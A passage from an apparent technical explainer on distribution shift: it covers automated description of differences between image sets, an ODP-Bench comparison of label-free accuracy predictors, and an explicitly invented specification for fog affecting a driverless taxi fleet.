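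The researchers also compared pedestrians in Singapore and Boston. Five of the top eight descriptions concerned construction, including people in work vests and people in construction zones. An engineer moving a fleet from Boston to Singapore might not think to list construction workers, who dress and behave differently from other pedestrians. The separation was weak, with an AUC of about 0.54 for the lower-ranked descriptions, because most pedestrians in both cities are not construction workers.

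Accuracy fell sharply once more than about half of the images were filler from outside the sets being compared. The method is therefore likely to miss rare objects. For example, only 42 of the 784,444 vehicles labelled in one driving dataset are ambulances. Three samples of 20 vehicles would include an ambulance about once in 300 attempts, and the model is unlikely to propose a difference that is absent from its samples.

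A simpler version, in which the model proposes and ranks differences in one step, can also report differences that don't exist. After the researchers had completely mixed the two sets, it still reported the original difference 35% of the time. An engineer should therefore count how often each described condition occurs in new images from both places before adding it to the specification.

### Predicting performance without labels

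Several methods try to predict a model's performance from unlabelled field data. Some use the model's confidence, and others check how often different models agree. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods on 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets, none of them from driving. It calculated the rank correlation between each method's predicted scores and the models' actual accuracy. A correlation of 1 means the method put the models in the right order.

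| Test data | Shift | Average correlation | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption | 0.75 | 9 of 10 |
| NICO++ | Different backgrounds | 0.71 | 9 of 10 |
| iWildCam | New camera locations | 0.33 | 0 of 10 |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | 0.19 | 2 of 10 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays of ill women only | −0.25 | 1 of 10 |

The averages understate the contrast between artificial and real shifts because they include one method whose score generally moves in the opposite direction to the others, with a correlation of −0.83 on CIFAR-10-C. Without that method, the average correlations are 0.92 for CIFAR-10-C, 0.17 for Camelyon17 and −0.34 for CheXpert.

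No method is a safe choice for a new hospital. Agreement between models had a correlation of 0.99 on CIFAR-10-C but −0.64 on Camelyon17. The best method on Camelyon17 had a correlation of 0.80 there but −0.79 on CheXpert. A developer can't know whether a method will work on new data without labelling some of it, and with a few hundred labelled cases they could measure the accuracy directly.

### A completed specification for fog

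Port Ellery, its taxi fleet and all the figures below are invented. Three years of sensor records contain 225 fog episodes, or 75 a year. If episodes arrive independently, next year's count has a variance of 75 and the estimate of 75 has a variance of 225/3², or 25, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of 10. Splitting a 5% risk of false rejection equally across three tests leaves 1.7% for each, so next year's count can differ from 75 by up to 2.4 standard deviations, or 24 episodes, in either direction. For the Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, lowering the risk from 5% to 1.7% raises the factor used to calculate the threshold from 1.36 to 1.55. With 225 old and 75 new episodes, the threshold is 0.21.

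| Entry | Fog in Port Ellery (invented) |
|---|---|
| Scope | 50 driverless taxis, all hours, all year; software version 4.1 |
| Variable | Visibility in metres (distance at which transmission falls to 5%), one-minute averages; fog is below 1,000 m |
| Distribution in service | Mean 290 m, standard deviation 230 m; one peak and a long upper tail; median 220 m, a tenth of fog minutes below 70 m |
| Distribution in training | Mean 490 m, standard deviation 240 m; nearly symmetric; median 450 m, a tenth of fog minutes below 200 m |
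| Effect on images | At median visibility, an object 50 m away keeps 51% of its contrast, against 72% in training |
| Type of shift | Covariate shift; nobody has checked whether pedestrians cross differently in fog |
| Frequency | 3% of operating hours, against 0.5% in training; 75 episodes a year, 60 of them from October to February |
| Duration | Mean 3.5 hours; a tenth of episodes exceed 8 hours, as the two-state fog model predicts; visibility typically takes 25 minutes to fall from 1,000 m to 200 m |
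| Companions | 55% of fog hours are dark, 70% have wet roads and 45% have both |
| Evidence | Measured: visibility, frequency and duration, from three roadside sensors, September 2023 to August 2026. Measured for one winter only: companions, from fleet records. Calculated: contrast, from the fog equation |
| Gaps | From the audit table: only four separate fog episodes in training, and none at night below 100 m. No sensor on the hill roads. No records of freezing fog. Too few data to test the companions |
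| Test that would reject it | Over the next full year, any one of these: fewer than 51 or more than 99 episodes; a Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap above 0.21 between old and new episodes in median visibility; the same gap in duration |
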